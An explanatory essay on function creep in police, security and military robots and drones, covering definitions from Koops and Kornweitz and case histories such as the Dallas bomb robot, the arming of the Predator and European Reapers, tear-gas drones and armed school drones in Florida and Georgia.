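# Function creep in deployed police, security and military robots, and how to constrain it

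## What function creep means for a robot

Function creep is the gradual expansion of a system's uses beyond those its owner stated when introducing it, in a way that changes the system's character. Scholars mostly apply the term to databases and surveillance systems, but function creep can also happen to the drones and ground robots that police forces, security firms and armies now own. For example, a city might buy a drone to look for missing people, then some years later fit it with a loudspeaker, use it to follow a demonstration, or send its video to an agency that had no part in the purchase.

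### Platforms, payloads and who is steering

Lawyers and engineers have no agreed definition of a robot. *Regulating Police Robots*, a 2023 survey by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari of police robots and the American law on them, defines a robot broadly as a mechanical object that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the world. That covers bomb-disposal robots on wheels or treads, aerial drones, and four-legged machines such as Boston Dynamics' Spot, which the New York and Los Angeles police have adopted. Some models can be thrown through a window, and others can swim. In 2018 the police of Chula Vista, California, began launching drones from the roof of their headquarters to answer emergency calls, and by the time of the survey they had sent drones to more than 16,000 calls.

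Security robots overlap with police robots. Both schools and police departments have used the Knightscope K5, a patrol robot with thermal cameras. Military robots, which include aerial drones and remote-controlled ground vehicles, also overlap with police robots. The Regulatory Review's *The Future of Policing* (2017) quotes the law professor Elizabeth Joh as writing that "what develops first in the military often finds its way to domestic policing."

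A robot's platform is the drone or ground robot itself, and its payload is whatever it carries, such as a camera, a gripping arm, a licence-plate reader, a loudspeaker, an irritant spray or a gun. Payloads can be changed, so "unarmed" describes a robot's equipment on a given day, not a permanent property of the machine. In 2016, Dallas police turned a bomb-disposal robot into a weapon by attaching a pound of explosive to it, as Joh recounts in *Police Robots Need to Be Regulated to Avoid Potential Risks*.

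The other distinction is between remotely operated robots, which a person steers, as an officer did in Dallas, and autonomous robots, which select some of their own actions. Isaacs and colleagues describe a spectrum between the two. A remotely operated robot may still brake by itself before it hits a wall. Under supervisory control, an operator sends the robot to a place, watches its progress and can override it. Under what they call executive control, the operator sets only a general goal, such as patrolling a car park, and the robot does the rest. The same robot can operate at different points on this spectrum for different jobs, so a department can make a robot it already owns more autonomous without anyone on the street seeing a difference.

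### Koops's definition

For decades, writers used "function creep" without saying exactly what they meant by it. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data.

"Proper activity" means what the system is supposed to do, which is much narrower than what it can do. For a public robot, the best available record of this is the stated use, meaning the purpose the agency gave the public, a council or a regulator when it acquired the machine. If nobody wrote a purpose down, or the purpose was something as broad as "public safety", critics have little to measure a later change against.

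"Transformative" means a change in kind. A department that flies its search drone on sixty searches a year instead of twenty is only using it more. If it starts flying the drone over political rallies, the drone has become a different kind of tool, even if the flight time and the camera are the same.

"Imperceptibly" is the part most easily misread, especially for robots, since anyone can see a tear-gas canister bolted to a machine. An earlier abstract of the article is clearer. In it, Koops distinguishes function creep from ordinary innovation on the grounds that people do not sufficiently acknowledge the change as transformative. They miss the significance of the change, often because it arrived in steps that each looked like a small extension of the last. The word "creep" also suggests stealth and uncanniness, and Koops observes that the literature was neither clear nor coherent about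 what was wrong with function creep.

The change is "contestable" because nobody treated it as a decision, so nobody had the argument that a decision of that size would normally provoke. People who call something function creep are demanding that argument, and the demand can be fair even if the new use turns out to be a good one. For example, if a rescue drone ends up being used to find gas leaks, that may be function creep and still be worth continuing.

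*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) treats function creep as outward expansion only, and describes a kind of drift this leaves out, in which a system keeps its overall role but gives more and more weight to one part of it. For example, a drone might keep answering emergency calls while its operators come to care less about helping the caller and more about gathering evidence. Koops's wording, a change in "proper activity", seems broad enough to cover this, but the popular definition of function creep as "expansion" is not.

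### Kornweitz's objection

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Arif Kornweitz, a researcher on AI ethics in humanitarian work, disputes the premise of this account, arguing that algorithmic systems "are built to be repurposed". Flexibility is one of their main selling points, so a new use is the system working normally, and the term "function creep" makes a routine event look like an accident. The term also suggests that somebody controlled the system beforehand.

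In Kornweitz's main case, the mere possibility of a new use for data put people in danger, although the data had no new function. The United Nations World Food Programme keeps biometric data on aid recipients. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analytics and defence company, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. The Programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. No rule about how the data could be processed would have protected the workers.

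An experiment on police software gives the argument some technical support. Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025), in *Emergent AI Surveillance*, studied object search, in which an investigator supplies a picture of an object, such as a car, and the software finds every appearance of it in hours of footage. They trained models only on datasets that contained no people, but the models could still pick out the same individual across different images. They reached a mean average precision (a score for how well a search ranks the correct matches) of up to 87.2%. A police force could therefore buy software in good faith to find objects and end up with software that can also find people. The experiment shows this ability only on test datasets, and usage records would be needed to establish whether any force has used it.

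The objection largely applies to robots, since manufacturers sell platforms with mounts for interchangeable payloads. But Kornweitz is more convincing about what to expect than about terminology. If every new use is normal, the word "creep" no longer distinguishes a new camera lens from a new gun, and a council needs that distinction.

The two views lead to different kinds of control. Koops's remedy, as Kornweitz reports it, is regular assessment. Those responsible review what the system now does and discuss possible creep. Where creep has occurred, they either argue that the change fits the system's purpose or take measures to make it more acceptable. This assumes that the purpose is known and that the owner is willing to be questioned about it. Kornweitz holds that a system's purpose reflects who had the power to define it, and that creep happens partly because people believe designers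 can control use. Kornweitz would have people look for creep actively, to find out whom a system fails. For a buyer of robots, the practical lesson is to plan for every use the hardware permits, regardless of what the seller promises, and to distrust purpose limits that exist only in software.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for identifying AI agents in China, takes a position between the two. It argues that no technical protocol can remove the governance risk that a tracing power will spread from serious crime to petty infractions, and it would rely on institutions to make such spread detectable and reversible.

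### What function creep is not

The closest related term is "mission creep", which the University of Bristol's teaching page *Technology and “Mission Creep”* defines as the expansion of a project or mission beyond its original goals. Strictly, mission creep is when an organisation takes on new aims, while function creep is when a tool acquires new uses. A bomb squad that starts serving drug warrants has a larger mission even if it buys no new equipment. Writers on police technology mostly use the two terms interchangeably.

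A dual-use technology can, from the start, serve both civilian and military ends, or both helpful and harmful ones. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms for disaster response, finds this narrow definition too simple. Data, algorithms, procurement models and even categories move between rescue, policing, border control and war, so a system for identifying vulnerable people may later be used to identify "suspicious" ones. Dual use makes such a change possible, and function creep occurs when the change happens without anyone acknowledging how large it is. Longo's warning that a casualty-triage system "should not quietly become a surveillance or targeting system" refers to function creep, since "quietly" implies that the change goes unacknowledged.

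Misuse also differs from function creep. An officer who flies the department's drone over a former partner's garden breaks the rules but doesn't change the drone's proper activity. If supervisors learn of such flights and let them become customary, the misuse becomes function creep.

An openly approved expansion doesn't count either. When a council debates in public whether its police may arm a robot and votes yes, the public argument that Koops wants has taken place, even if the decision is a terrible one. Dallas also fits the definition poorly, because police armed that robot suddenly and deliberately, in a single improvised act. Any creep would lie in departments later coming to treat armed robots as ordinary equipment.

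Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) traces how Swedish powers to monitor people before any crime has occurred grew over five decades. Some of that growth was function creep in the usual sense. In the early 1970s parliament allowed preventive phone-tapping only against foreigners whom the state considered members of terrorist organisations but could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. A committee in the late 1980s called further exceptions "out of the question". In 2007, after the attacks in New York, Madrid and London, the government extended preventive surveillance much more widely and cited the old exception as a precedent.

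Altered affordances are a separate case. An affordance is what a technology lets its user do, and when affordances change, an unchanged rule can have a greater effect. Swedish legislators kept describing telephone metadata as much less sensitive than the content of calls, reusing the same analysis almost word for word, even as metadata changed from a list of numbers dialled on a landline into a minute-by-minute record of where a person went. Similarly, a policy that lets a drone "record video" permits more once software makes the video searchable by face.

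In a safeguard rollback, the purpose stays roughly constant while the protections around it weaken. Sweden's 2007 law required particular reasons to assume that a specific individual would commit a serious crime. An evaluation found that standard hard to meet in practice, and in 2015 the legislature replaced it with a lower one based on risk. Naarttijärvi notes that such changes are technical and attract little public interest. Similarly, a police department might require its chief to approve every robot deployment, then later let any shift supervisor do so because the chief is hard to reach at night, a change that would not appear in a list of the robot's permitted uses.

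### Five ways a robot can change

Koops wrote about systems that process data, but a robot does more than that. According to an opinion piece on Common Dreams (2022), police robots "represent an extension of officers' power to act in the physical world". An agency can in principle delete data it should not have shared, but it cannot undo an injury. Robots can also change in ways a database cannot, because someone can attach a new object to them or drive them to a new place. Koops's definition still works for robots if we remove "data-processing" and replace "proper activity" with the stated use.

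An invented example shows the ways function creep can happen. A police department buys a four-legged robot with a camera and tells the city council that officers will use it to look inside buildings where someone is holding hostages. An officer steers the robot by remote control.

Payload change happens when a robot gets new equipment. The negotiators ask for a loudspeaker and microphone to talk to the hostage-taker. This serves the stated use, and few people would call it creep. Two years later, the same mount holds a canister of tear gas, a less-lethal weapon, meaning it is intended to incapacitate without killing, though it can kill. The paperwork for the two additions may look the same, but the canister gives a robot that could only watch and talk the ability to hurt someone.

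A software update can change what a robot does without changing its hardware. For example, the manufacturer might send an update that lets the robot patrol a route by itself and adds a tool to search stored video for a particular person. A robot that the council approved as remotely operated would then operate autonomously some of the time.

Task change requires no new parts or code. A police department might buy a robot for hostage scenes, but these are rare, the robot was expensive, and its operators need practice. So the department sends it to a suspect who has barricaded himself in alone, then to routine searches, then to complaints about people sleeping in a park. Police in Honolulu have already used a robot dog to check the temperature of unhoused people, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

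Data change can happen while the robot is in storage. Suppose a police team uses a robot to record video inside a flat to locate a hostage, and the video stays on a server. Detectives might later search it for evidence in a drugs case, and an immigration agency might be given a login. Airline passenger records are a real parallel. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) describes that system as vulnerable to gradual expansion into new domains.

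Operator change occurs when a different organisation starts using the robot. The department might lend it to a neighbouring force or sell it to a private security company, neither of which is bound by the department's promise to the council to keep it for hostage scenes. Surplus military equipment reaches American police in a similar way, and Joh's earlier article *Policing Police Robots* predicted that federal money would bring robots to local departments as it had brought them body cameras.

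Several of these changes can accumulate in one robot. A borrowed robot with an updated search tool and a gas canister may be the result of three small decisions by three people, none of whom considered the combined result. Each kind of change also has to be looked for in a different place. Payload changes appear in purchase orders, software changes in version histories, task changes in deployment logs, data changes in access records, and operator changes in loan or sale agreements. If a department keeps one of these records well and the others badly, the best-recorded change will look like the most common one.

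### The slippery slope, premise by premise

Most public opposition to police robots rests on the prediction that if the police get a robot for rare emergencies, they will end up using it, armed, on ordinary people. This is a slippery-slope argument. Such arguments are not fallacious by form, despite their poor reputation, and readers can check their premises one at a time. The breakdown below follows the structure set out in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (Walton, 2015).

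1. An agency is considering a first step, for instance the purchase of an unarmed robot for hostage scenes. The evidence needed is a dated record of the stated use.
2. That step makes further steps likely. Case histories can show that it has happened, but to say how likely it is one also needs to know how many robots stayed within their original use, and contented owners of unaltered robots rarely make the news. A plausible mechanism helps. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, includes among such mechanisms the "cost-lowering" slope, and a robot fits that description well: once a department owns the platform and has trained its operators, a new payload costs only the price of the payload. Sweden supplies another mechanism, in which each step becomes the precedent for the next.
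3. Between the acceptable uses and the unacceptable ones lies a grey zone with no obvious place to stop. Use policies are the evidence here, together with records of how officers have applied elastic terms such as "critical incident".
4. Somewhere in that zone the people in charge lose the ability to stop. This takes examples of failed attempts to halt an expansion, set against the successful ones. Both exist. Sweden's limit on preventive surveillance gave way, but only after more than thirty years and a series of terrorist attacks. San Francisco approved the use of force by police robots in 2022 and, as Isaacs and colleagues note, revoked the approval after a public backlash.
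5. The end of the sequence is bad enough to outweigh the benefits of the first step. This calls for injury records and for experiments on whether distance makes officers quicker or slower to use force. Isaacs and colleagues find reasonable arguments on both sides: an officer who is in no danger can afford to wait, but may also come to see the suspect as a figure on a screen.

EFF makes the argument more carefully than most. It places the first step at the first weapon, not the first robot, and wants a complete ban on arming police robots, whether remotely operated or autonomous. Its best evidence for the slide is the cell-site simulator, a device that mimics a phone mast to locate phones. By EFF's account, developers made these for foreign battlefields, American agencies brought them home to fight terrorism, and police eventually used one to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food. Here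 a change of operator was followed by a change of task. But this is a single technology, which EFF chose because its use had expanded, and it involves no weapon. The example makes the second premise credible but doesn't show how often robots would follow the same path.

Walton conceded that hardly any slippery-slope arguments in the literature satisfy every requirement. In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, the philosopher Hugh LaFollette accepts that cogent ones exist but thinks it prudent to avoid them in moral and political debate because they are so often fallacious. His advice goes too far for decisions about equipment, where agencies could record much of the evidence if required to. The case for or against a ban depends mostly on the fourth premise. If councils, regulators and manufacturers can reliably stop an expansion partway, a city can buy the hostage robot and still refuse the gas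 canister.

Three constraints are supposed to give them that ability. Licensing conditions state the allowed uses in writing and set a penalty for exceeding them. A manufacturer imposes these conditions by contract (a vendor licence), or a public authority attaches them to its permission (a permit). A use-policy audit compares what an agency did with its own written rules, so that small steps become visible while they can still be reversed. A technical lockout is a hardware or software feature that blocks a forbidden use even if the operator wants it.

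## Case histories of unarmed drones and robots that were later armed

Case histories are the usual evidence that an agency that buys an unarmed robot is likely to end up with an armed one. The facts that matter in each case are the robot's stated use, what changed, who decided, which rule applied and what followed. The public record of these facts is fairly complete for the Dallas police, the American Predator drone and several European air forces, but much less complete for drones that drop tear gas and robot dogs with guns. In all of these cases, people controlled the machine and its weapon remotely, and none of the machines chose its own targets.

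### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an Army reservist, opened fire on police officers at a protest in Dallas, killing five and wounding seven. Officers cornered him in a community college building and, after hours of negotiation and gunfire, killed him with a bomb carried by a robot. No American police force had done this before, according to experts in The Texas Tribune's *Police Use of Robot to Kill Dallas Suspect Unprecedented, Experts Say*.

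The robot was a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1, which is remotely operated and has a camera and an arm that can lift 60 to 145 pounds, depending on how far it reaches. Police normally use such robots to look over crime scenes, help in hostage negotiations and defuse bombs, according to James (2016), in *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, a briefing for the US Congress. When the talks failed, police chief David Brown told his tactical team to find a way to stop Johnson without endangering more officers. They used the robot to place about a pound of the plastic explosive C-4 behind a wall next to Johnson, then detonated it.

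Brown said on CNN that his officers "improvised this whole idea in about 15, 20 minutes". They could act that quickly because the robot didn't need to be modified. Its arm was made to carry objects, and police robots sometimes place charges against locked doors when officers don't want to get close, but using a robot this way against a person behind a wall was new.

MuckRock, a site that publishes government records, asked the department for all its training materials on the robot. *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* reports that the site received twelve pages, including screenshots of social media posts and a seven-slide presentation from April 2003. Nothing in them concerned using the robot as a weapon. This is decent evidence that Dallas had no plan for such an attack, though a department may teach its officers things it never writes down. A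 criminologist and former police officer told the Tribune that American soldiers in Iraq had already used bomb robots against combatants.

No rule about robots applied, so the police relied on the ordinary law of deadly force. James quotes one expert who held that circumstances which justify lethal force justify it "in essentially every form", which would make a robot with a bomb legally much like a sniper with a rifle. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reported that a grand jury declined to charge the officers in 2018. A grand jury decides only whether to bring criminal charges, not whether police departments should have the tactic at all, and no other body publicly took up that question for Dallas.

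Brown said at a news conference the next morning that there was "no other option", but outsiders had little evidence for this beyond his word. Officials refused requests from the Associated Press and other news organisations for the autopsies, ballistics reports and transcripts of the negotiations, citing the open investigation. Brown described the decision in his autobiography, but said he had deliberately not looked at the investigative file while writing it.

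Some police officials worried that Dallas would set a precedent, while other experts expected departments to copy it rarely because the circumstances were so unusual. James mentions that police had already fitted robots to deliver flash grenades, smoke grenades and tear gas before Dallas. Those additions fit the definition of function creep better than the bomb does, because each turned a bomb-disposal robot into something that could be used against people, and hardly anyone outside policing remarked on the change.

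### The Predator, 2000 to 2001

The US Air Force took about seventeen months to arm its Predator drone, a process that involved funding, engineering and legal work. The drone was originally developed for surveillance. In 1993 President Clinton complained that neither the military nor the intelligence agencies could find the Serb artillery that was shelling Sarajevo. In a memo that July, the Pentagon asked for a drone that could fly 500 miles, circle for at least a day and carry 400 to 500 pounds of sensors. The aircraft the Pentagon bought in 1994 was unarmed and remotely operated, according to the National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), a collection of declassified documents. It was designated RQ-1, with the R standing for reconnaissance.

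The first change to the Predator drone was a laser designator, which let it take part in an attack without firing anything, by marking a target for another aircraft's weapon to home in on. During the 1999 air war over Kosovo, Predator crews could see a Serbian tank on video but could only describe its position by voice to the pilots who were supposed to bomb it. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) recounts that in April the Air Force told Big Safari, its office for rapid purchases, to fit the drone with a designator within three weeks.

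General John Jumper, who had commanded American air forces in Europe during that war, called a missile "the next logical step". He announced the plan on 1 May 2000, as head of Air Combat Command, and on 21 June ordered work to begin with the Hellfire, an anti-tank missile that Army helicopters carried. The reasons were mostly practical. Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator* recounts that the Air Force's own candidates were years away, while the Army had more than 11,000 Hellfires in stock. Each weighed 98 pounds, and the lowest estimate for fitting them to the drone was $485,000. That was less than a thousandth of the cost of the whole Predator programme, which an Air Force colonel writing that June put at $600 million. Even with the $3 million Jumper ended up providing, this is a clear example of Volokh's "cost-lowering" slope.

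The aircraft needed substantial changes before it could fire a missile. Its wings could hold 100 pounds at each mounting point, which left almost no capacity for a launcher on top of the missile. The spring that held a Hellfire on its rail until firing took 600 pounds of force to release, and engineers had to cut that to about 235 or risk tearing the wing off. Nobody knew at first whether the missile's exhaust would damage the drone's tail.

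The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was also an obstacle. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and the ban covered any such vehicle that delivered weapons. A Predator armed with a Hellfire took off from the ground, had wings and no pilot, and delivered a weapon. The State Department's general counsel concluded that it would be a banned missile. Because of the same treaty, Congress had earlier limited the authority of the Pentagon's joint drone office to "nonlethal" drones.

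Flight International reported that the Air Force had planned to start weapons tests on 17 November 2000 but suspended them while lawyers reviewed whether they were legal. Richard Clarke, of the National Security Council staff, settled the question by arguing that a cruise missile has a warhead, whereas the Predator was only a platform, with landing gear, that was meant to return. His reasoning depended on treating the platform and the payload as separate things. The Pentagon certified the tests as lawful on 21 December.

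The treaty delayed the work by about five weeks and forced officials to stop, request a review and sign a certification. That certification, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Compliance Certification of Predator Tests and the DARPA/USAF X-45A* (2000), covered weapons tests as the Air Force had described them to the reviewers, and required another review if the plans changed in a way that raised treaty concerns. The written reasons remain classified, so outsiders cannot judge them.

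Meanwhile the target changed. In September 2000 an Air Force unit began flying unarmed Predators over Afghanistan for the CIA, and filmed Osama bin Laden at least twice. By July 2001 the White House had asked for Predators "capable of being armed" to be in place by September. On the day of that request, the Air Force wrote to ten members of Congress that it was moving $2.275 million to "complete the Hellfire demonstration". The National Security Archive concludes that the real purpose was to have armed drones ready for a possible mission to kill bin Laden. This letter comes closer than anything else in the Predator's history to function creep in Koops's sense, because the Air Force described a large change as the completion of a small one.

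On 7 October 2001, the first night of the Afghan war, a crew in a ground station at CIA headquarters in Virginia fired a Hellfire missile from a Predator drone in combat for the first time. They had been following the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. The missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men whom the Americans took to be his bodyguards. Jumper had wanted a way to hit fleeting targets on a battlefield, but the drone's first shot was part of a hunt for one man. Arming the Predator had led to a new task, and another agency, the CIA, was now using it too. Jumper's plan had been public from the start, but almost nobody outside the defence trade press was paying attention.

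### European air forces

European governments mostly took longer to decide whether to arm their drones, and argued about it more. France, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain bought Reapers, the Predator's larger successor, and flew them without weapons. Germany leased the Heron TP from an Israeli manufacturer. The table also includes two fleets whose owners left them unarmed.

| Country and drone | Original limit | Decision to arm | Years between | Latest known position |
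|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Reaper | Surveillance only, over the Sahel from 2014 | September 2017, by the defence minister | 3 | First strike in December 2019 |
| Germany, Heron TP | 2018 lease for unarmed reconnaissance | April 2022, by parliament's budget committee | 4 | On show as a reconnaissance aircraft in June 2026 |
| Italy, Reaper | Reconnaissance only, in practice | No single date; request to parliament by March 2022 | About 11, from the first request to Washington | Modernisation request in December 2025 |
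| Netherlands, Reaper | 2018 contract for four unarmed aircraft | May 2023, by the defence ministry, with parliament's support | 5 | First flight with practice munitions in August 2026 |
| Spain, Reaper | 2015 approval for four surveillance aircraft | November 2023, by the cabinet | 8 | Arming still planned in May 2025 |
| Germany, Heron 1 | Unarmed reconnaissance over Afghanistan and Mali | None | – | Stayed unarmed; the Heron TP succeeded it |
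| Switzerland, Hermes 900 | 2015 order for six unarmed aircraft | None | – | Still unarmed a decade after the order |

Of these cases, France moved fastest from deciding to arm its drones to using them in a strike. On 5 September 2017, defence minister Florence Parly announced that France would arm its six Reapers, most of which were in the Sahel. She promised that they would not become "killer robots" and that strict national and international rules would govern strikes, according to Associated Press' *France to arm military surveillance drones* (2017). Armed flights began in December 2019. Announcing them, Parly said, "This is a new capacity, not a change in doctrine," and that the rules of engagement were the same as for fighter aircraft, according to DW's *France deploys armed drones in the Sahel* (2019). The first strike came two days after the December announcement and killed seven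 people whom the ministry called Islamic extremists, according to CKPG Today's *France says it carries out first armed drone strike in Mali* (2019).

The Dutch case is the best documented. The military's original requirement, from 2011, included no weapons, and the 2018 contract was for four unarmed Reapers solely for intelligence and surveillance, as C4ISRNET (2023) reported. In November 2019, before the first aircraft had arrived, members of parliament asked whether the ministry should revise the requirement. The state secretary replied in January 2020, in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2020), that arming the aircraft was not in the defence plans but was technically possible. She added that the ministry had to keep looking into new ways of using the aircraft because its planned life was twenty years. Her reply shows that a stated use tends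 not to last because the machine remains in service after the situation that shaped the requirement has changed.

Parliament later voted in favour of arming the drones, and on 23 May 2023 a new state secretary announced that the government would do so. His letter, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2023), argued mainly that threats to Dutch troops had changed and that passing intelligence from an unarmed drone to another weapon wasted time. He put the investment at between €100 million and €250 million and expected a first armed capability in the third quarter of 2025. The first flight with munitions, using only practice ones, was on 20 August 2026, according to Barton's *Netherlands flies armed MQ-9A for first time*.

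The 2023 letter also shows how one country's decision to arm its drones makes it cheaper for the next country to do so. The Dutch copied the French weapons configuration because France had already done the software integration. They had also worked with France, Italy and Spain on software for other guided weapons. A parliament that debates arming its drones after its allies have done so also faces less technical risk and can cite those allies as precedent.

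Spain's cabinet approved the purchase of four surveillance Reapers in November 2015, according to the Spanish Ministry of Defence's *Spain to buy four MQ-9 Reaper RPAs* (2015). The drones had been in service for about two years when the air force's magazine announced the plan to arm them, which Air Recognition reported in February 2023. In November 2023 the cabinet approved a contract of about €13.4 million to buy and integrate Hellfire missiles, according to miragec14's blog post *Spanish Government Authorizes Weapon Integration for Air Force Drones* (2023). Eighteen months later, another blog post, *The capabilities of the Eurodrone* (2025), still described the arming as a plan.

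Germany argued longest over arming its drones, but it paid for aircraft that could carry weapons before it had decided to use them. The lease of June 2018 restricted the Heron TP to unarmed reconnaissance, according to Shephard Media's *Germany bites the bullet and arms Heron TPs*. Yet the defence ministry confirmed in the German government's *Bewaffnete unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge für die Bundeswehr*, an answer to parliament, that all the leased aircraft came ready to take weapons. Left Party members had foreseen that the drones might be armed, and the title of their questions to ministers, in the German government's *Beginn des deutschen Kampfdrohnenprogramms in Israel* (2019), already included the phrase "combat drone programme".

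The Social Democrats, then junior partners in Angela Merkel's coalition, blocked the weapons. AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022) links the reversal to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Jennings (2022) reported for the defence publisher Janes that the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, approved arming the drones on 6 April 2022, with about €150 million set aside. Overt Defense (2022) lists the committee's conditions: parliament's mandate for each mission must set the limits of armed use, drone operators must be stationed in the area of operations, and two committees must approve binding principles for using the weapons. The French and Spanish announcements include no comparable conditions.

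It is not clear that Germany has its armed drone yet. Wall reports in *Luftwaffe Sees Delay In Introducing Armed Heron TP* that the government expected a first capability in mid-2024, but the military situation in Israel delayed it. Jennings's *ILA 2026* describes sensors and communications gear on the Heron TP that flew at the Berlin air show in June 2026. Secrecy has also limited parliamentary control. In the German government's *Rüstungsimporte aus Israel* (2025), ministers refused to tell members of parliament which munition the drone would carry, even in classified form. They argued that such a detailed question amounted to excessive supervision of the executive.

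The leased drones may have been used in war under a different operator. In October 2023 Germany's defence minister approved a request from Israel to use two of them against Hamas, according to press reports cited in Shephard Media's *Germany green-lights Israel's use of Heron TP combat UAV on Hamas*. The conditions the Bundestag had negotiated were about German missions, but another air force would be flying these.

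The Italian case is the hardest to put a date on, and for that reason the most like function creep. Italy asked the United States for permission to arm its Reapers in about 2011, and the State Department granted it in 2015, according to International Business Times' *Italy US Reaper Drone Agreement*. Italy continued to use them only for reconnaissance. Then a defence planning document for 2021 to 2023, more than 200 pages long, briefly mentioned an update to the Reapers' "payload". L'Indipendente (2021), an Italian news site, took this as a sign that weapons were coming, though the meaning of "payload" was disputed. By March 2022 the military was openly asking parliament for weapons, while promising that their use would need separate authorisation later (L'Indipendente, 2022).

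A dossier from the Italian Parliament describes giving Italy's Reaper drones the ability to attack as a process "already begun". According to the Italian Senate, the defence minister sent parliament a modernisation programme for the Reapers in December 2025 that included "integration of the payload". The decision to arm the drones is hard to date, so anyone opposed to it would struggle to know when to object.

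Even when officials decided openly to arm a system, they tended to describe it as no great change. Jumper called it a logical step, and Parly said that doctrine was unchanged. According to both Dutch letters, firing from a Reaper is technically no different from firing from any crewed aircraft, because qualified people always make the decision. That is true of the moment of firing, but the same letters describe the combination of long surveillance and attack on one platform as a valuable new ability. Presenting a new ability as no great change comes close to what Koops meant by "imperceptibly".

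### Tear gas from the air and guns on robot dogs

In March 2018 Israeli forces flew drones over Palestinian protesters near the Gaza border fence and dropped tear-gas canisters on them. In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same to farmers who were trying to march on Delhi. The farmers had gathered at the Shambhu crossing, on the boundary with Punjab, and officials in Punjab objected that Haryana's drones had flown into their state. This territorial objection did not address whether police should gas a crowd from the air at all.

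The Dallas police used their robot against one man who had just killed five people, whereas gas from a drone falls on everyone in the area, and a canister can also injure whoever it hits. Supporters can reply that police have long fired the same gas from launchers on the ground, but a drone changes the reach as well as the angle, since it can get behind the front of a crowd, where people may have thought they were at a safe distance.

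Classifying either case as function creep requires a record of why the force acquired the drones, which news accounts of protests rarely include. If the force bought camera drones and later added a release mechanism, that was a payload change, but if it bought them to drop gas, it used them as intended.

Public displays of armed robot dogs leave a similar gap in the evidence, because they don't show that a force armed a patrol dog it already owned. The US Air Force has used the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by the American company Ghost Robotics, without weapons to patrol the edge of Tyndall air base in Florida. In October 2021 Ghost Robotics displayed the same model at an army trade show in Washington with a rifle made by SWORD International on its back. In May 2024 Chinese soldiers showed off a robot dog with a rifle during an exercise with Cambodia. These events show that the mount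 exists and that an army is interested. They also show buyers that companies other than a patrol robot's maker can turn it into a weapon.

### School drones in Florida and Georgia

Campus Guardian Angel's drones were armed from the start. The company, based in Austin, Texas, keeps them in protective boxes in school hallways, and remote pilots fly them at anyone who starts shooting. The drones are about the size of a pizza and can make a piercing chirp, fire pepper balls and ram a person at high speed. The chief executive has said the idea came from conversations with Ukrainian soldiers, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025).

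The Florida Department of Education announced in *Guardian Angel Drone Pilot Program Launches in Three Florida School Districts* (2025) that the drones would "distract active shooters" and send live audio and video to school guards and police. Ramming people and firing pepper balls go well beyond distraction. If a school later used the drones on a student with a knife, or to break up a fight, officials could argue about whether that was a new use, because the stated use was vague from the start.

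Florida's pilot has begun, at least in that the equipment is in the schools. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Deltona High School, north of Orlando, was the first to install the system, at the end of the 2025–26 school year, and that two more Florida schools shared in the $557,000 programme. In August 2026, WTXL, a Florida television station, found that drones were in place and in final preparation at high schools in all three districts, with 40 of them at Deltona.

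It is less certain whether testing has begun in Georgia. The state legislature put $550,000 in the 2026 budget for tests at five schools, planned to start in the autumn, and officials had confirmed four of the schools by late May, according to WABE's *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings*. On 28 August, Blad (2026) wrote in Education Week that schools in the two states would test the drones "as early as this school year", which does not confirm that Georgia had started.

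Nobody has yet shown that the drones work against a real attacker, and *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) called the approach unproven. EFF objects that the demonstrations involve crashing drones into stationary mannequins, that a gunman shooting at a small moving drone may hit people running away behind it, and that bystanders may get hurt in the confusion. The company's best reply is that a school shooting is already so dangerous that even a short distraction could save lives. That may be right, but if no shooting occurs at the three Florida schools, the pilot will not produce evidence either way, though it will test false alarms, upkeep and whether staff are comfortable with the drones.

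EFF also fears that school drones will make armed drones seem like a normal response to other policing problems. It notes that a public backlash made Axon, the maker of the Taser, pause its own plan for a school drone only a few years before another company went ahead with one.

### How the weapon arrives

How a machine comes to be armed largely determines who can object. In an emergency, nobody outside the command post can. The Dallas officers took perhaps twenty minutes, too little time for a council or court to review the plan. Only an existing rule, or a robot physically unable to carry the charge, could have made a difference. Even a rule might not have been enough, since a chief who sees no other option may break it and defend the choice afterwards.

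When governments decide openly whether to arm drones, opponents have years to object. In Germany, a party in the governing coalition blocked arming for about four years, and parliament then attached conditions to it. But so far, none of the five governments that moved towards arming has returned to a policy of unarmed flight.

Buying a new product such as the school drones also settles whether it will be armed, so a council has no later retrofit to question. Such products therefore belong in a separate count from retrofits. Army Recognition's *Germany Approves €540M Medium-Range Loitering Munition Procurement from Helsing and Stark Defence* reports that the Bundestag's budget committee approved €540 million for loitering munitions in February 2026. These drones are themselves weapons, which strike by crashing into a target, and nobody had promised that they would only take pictures.

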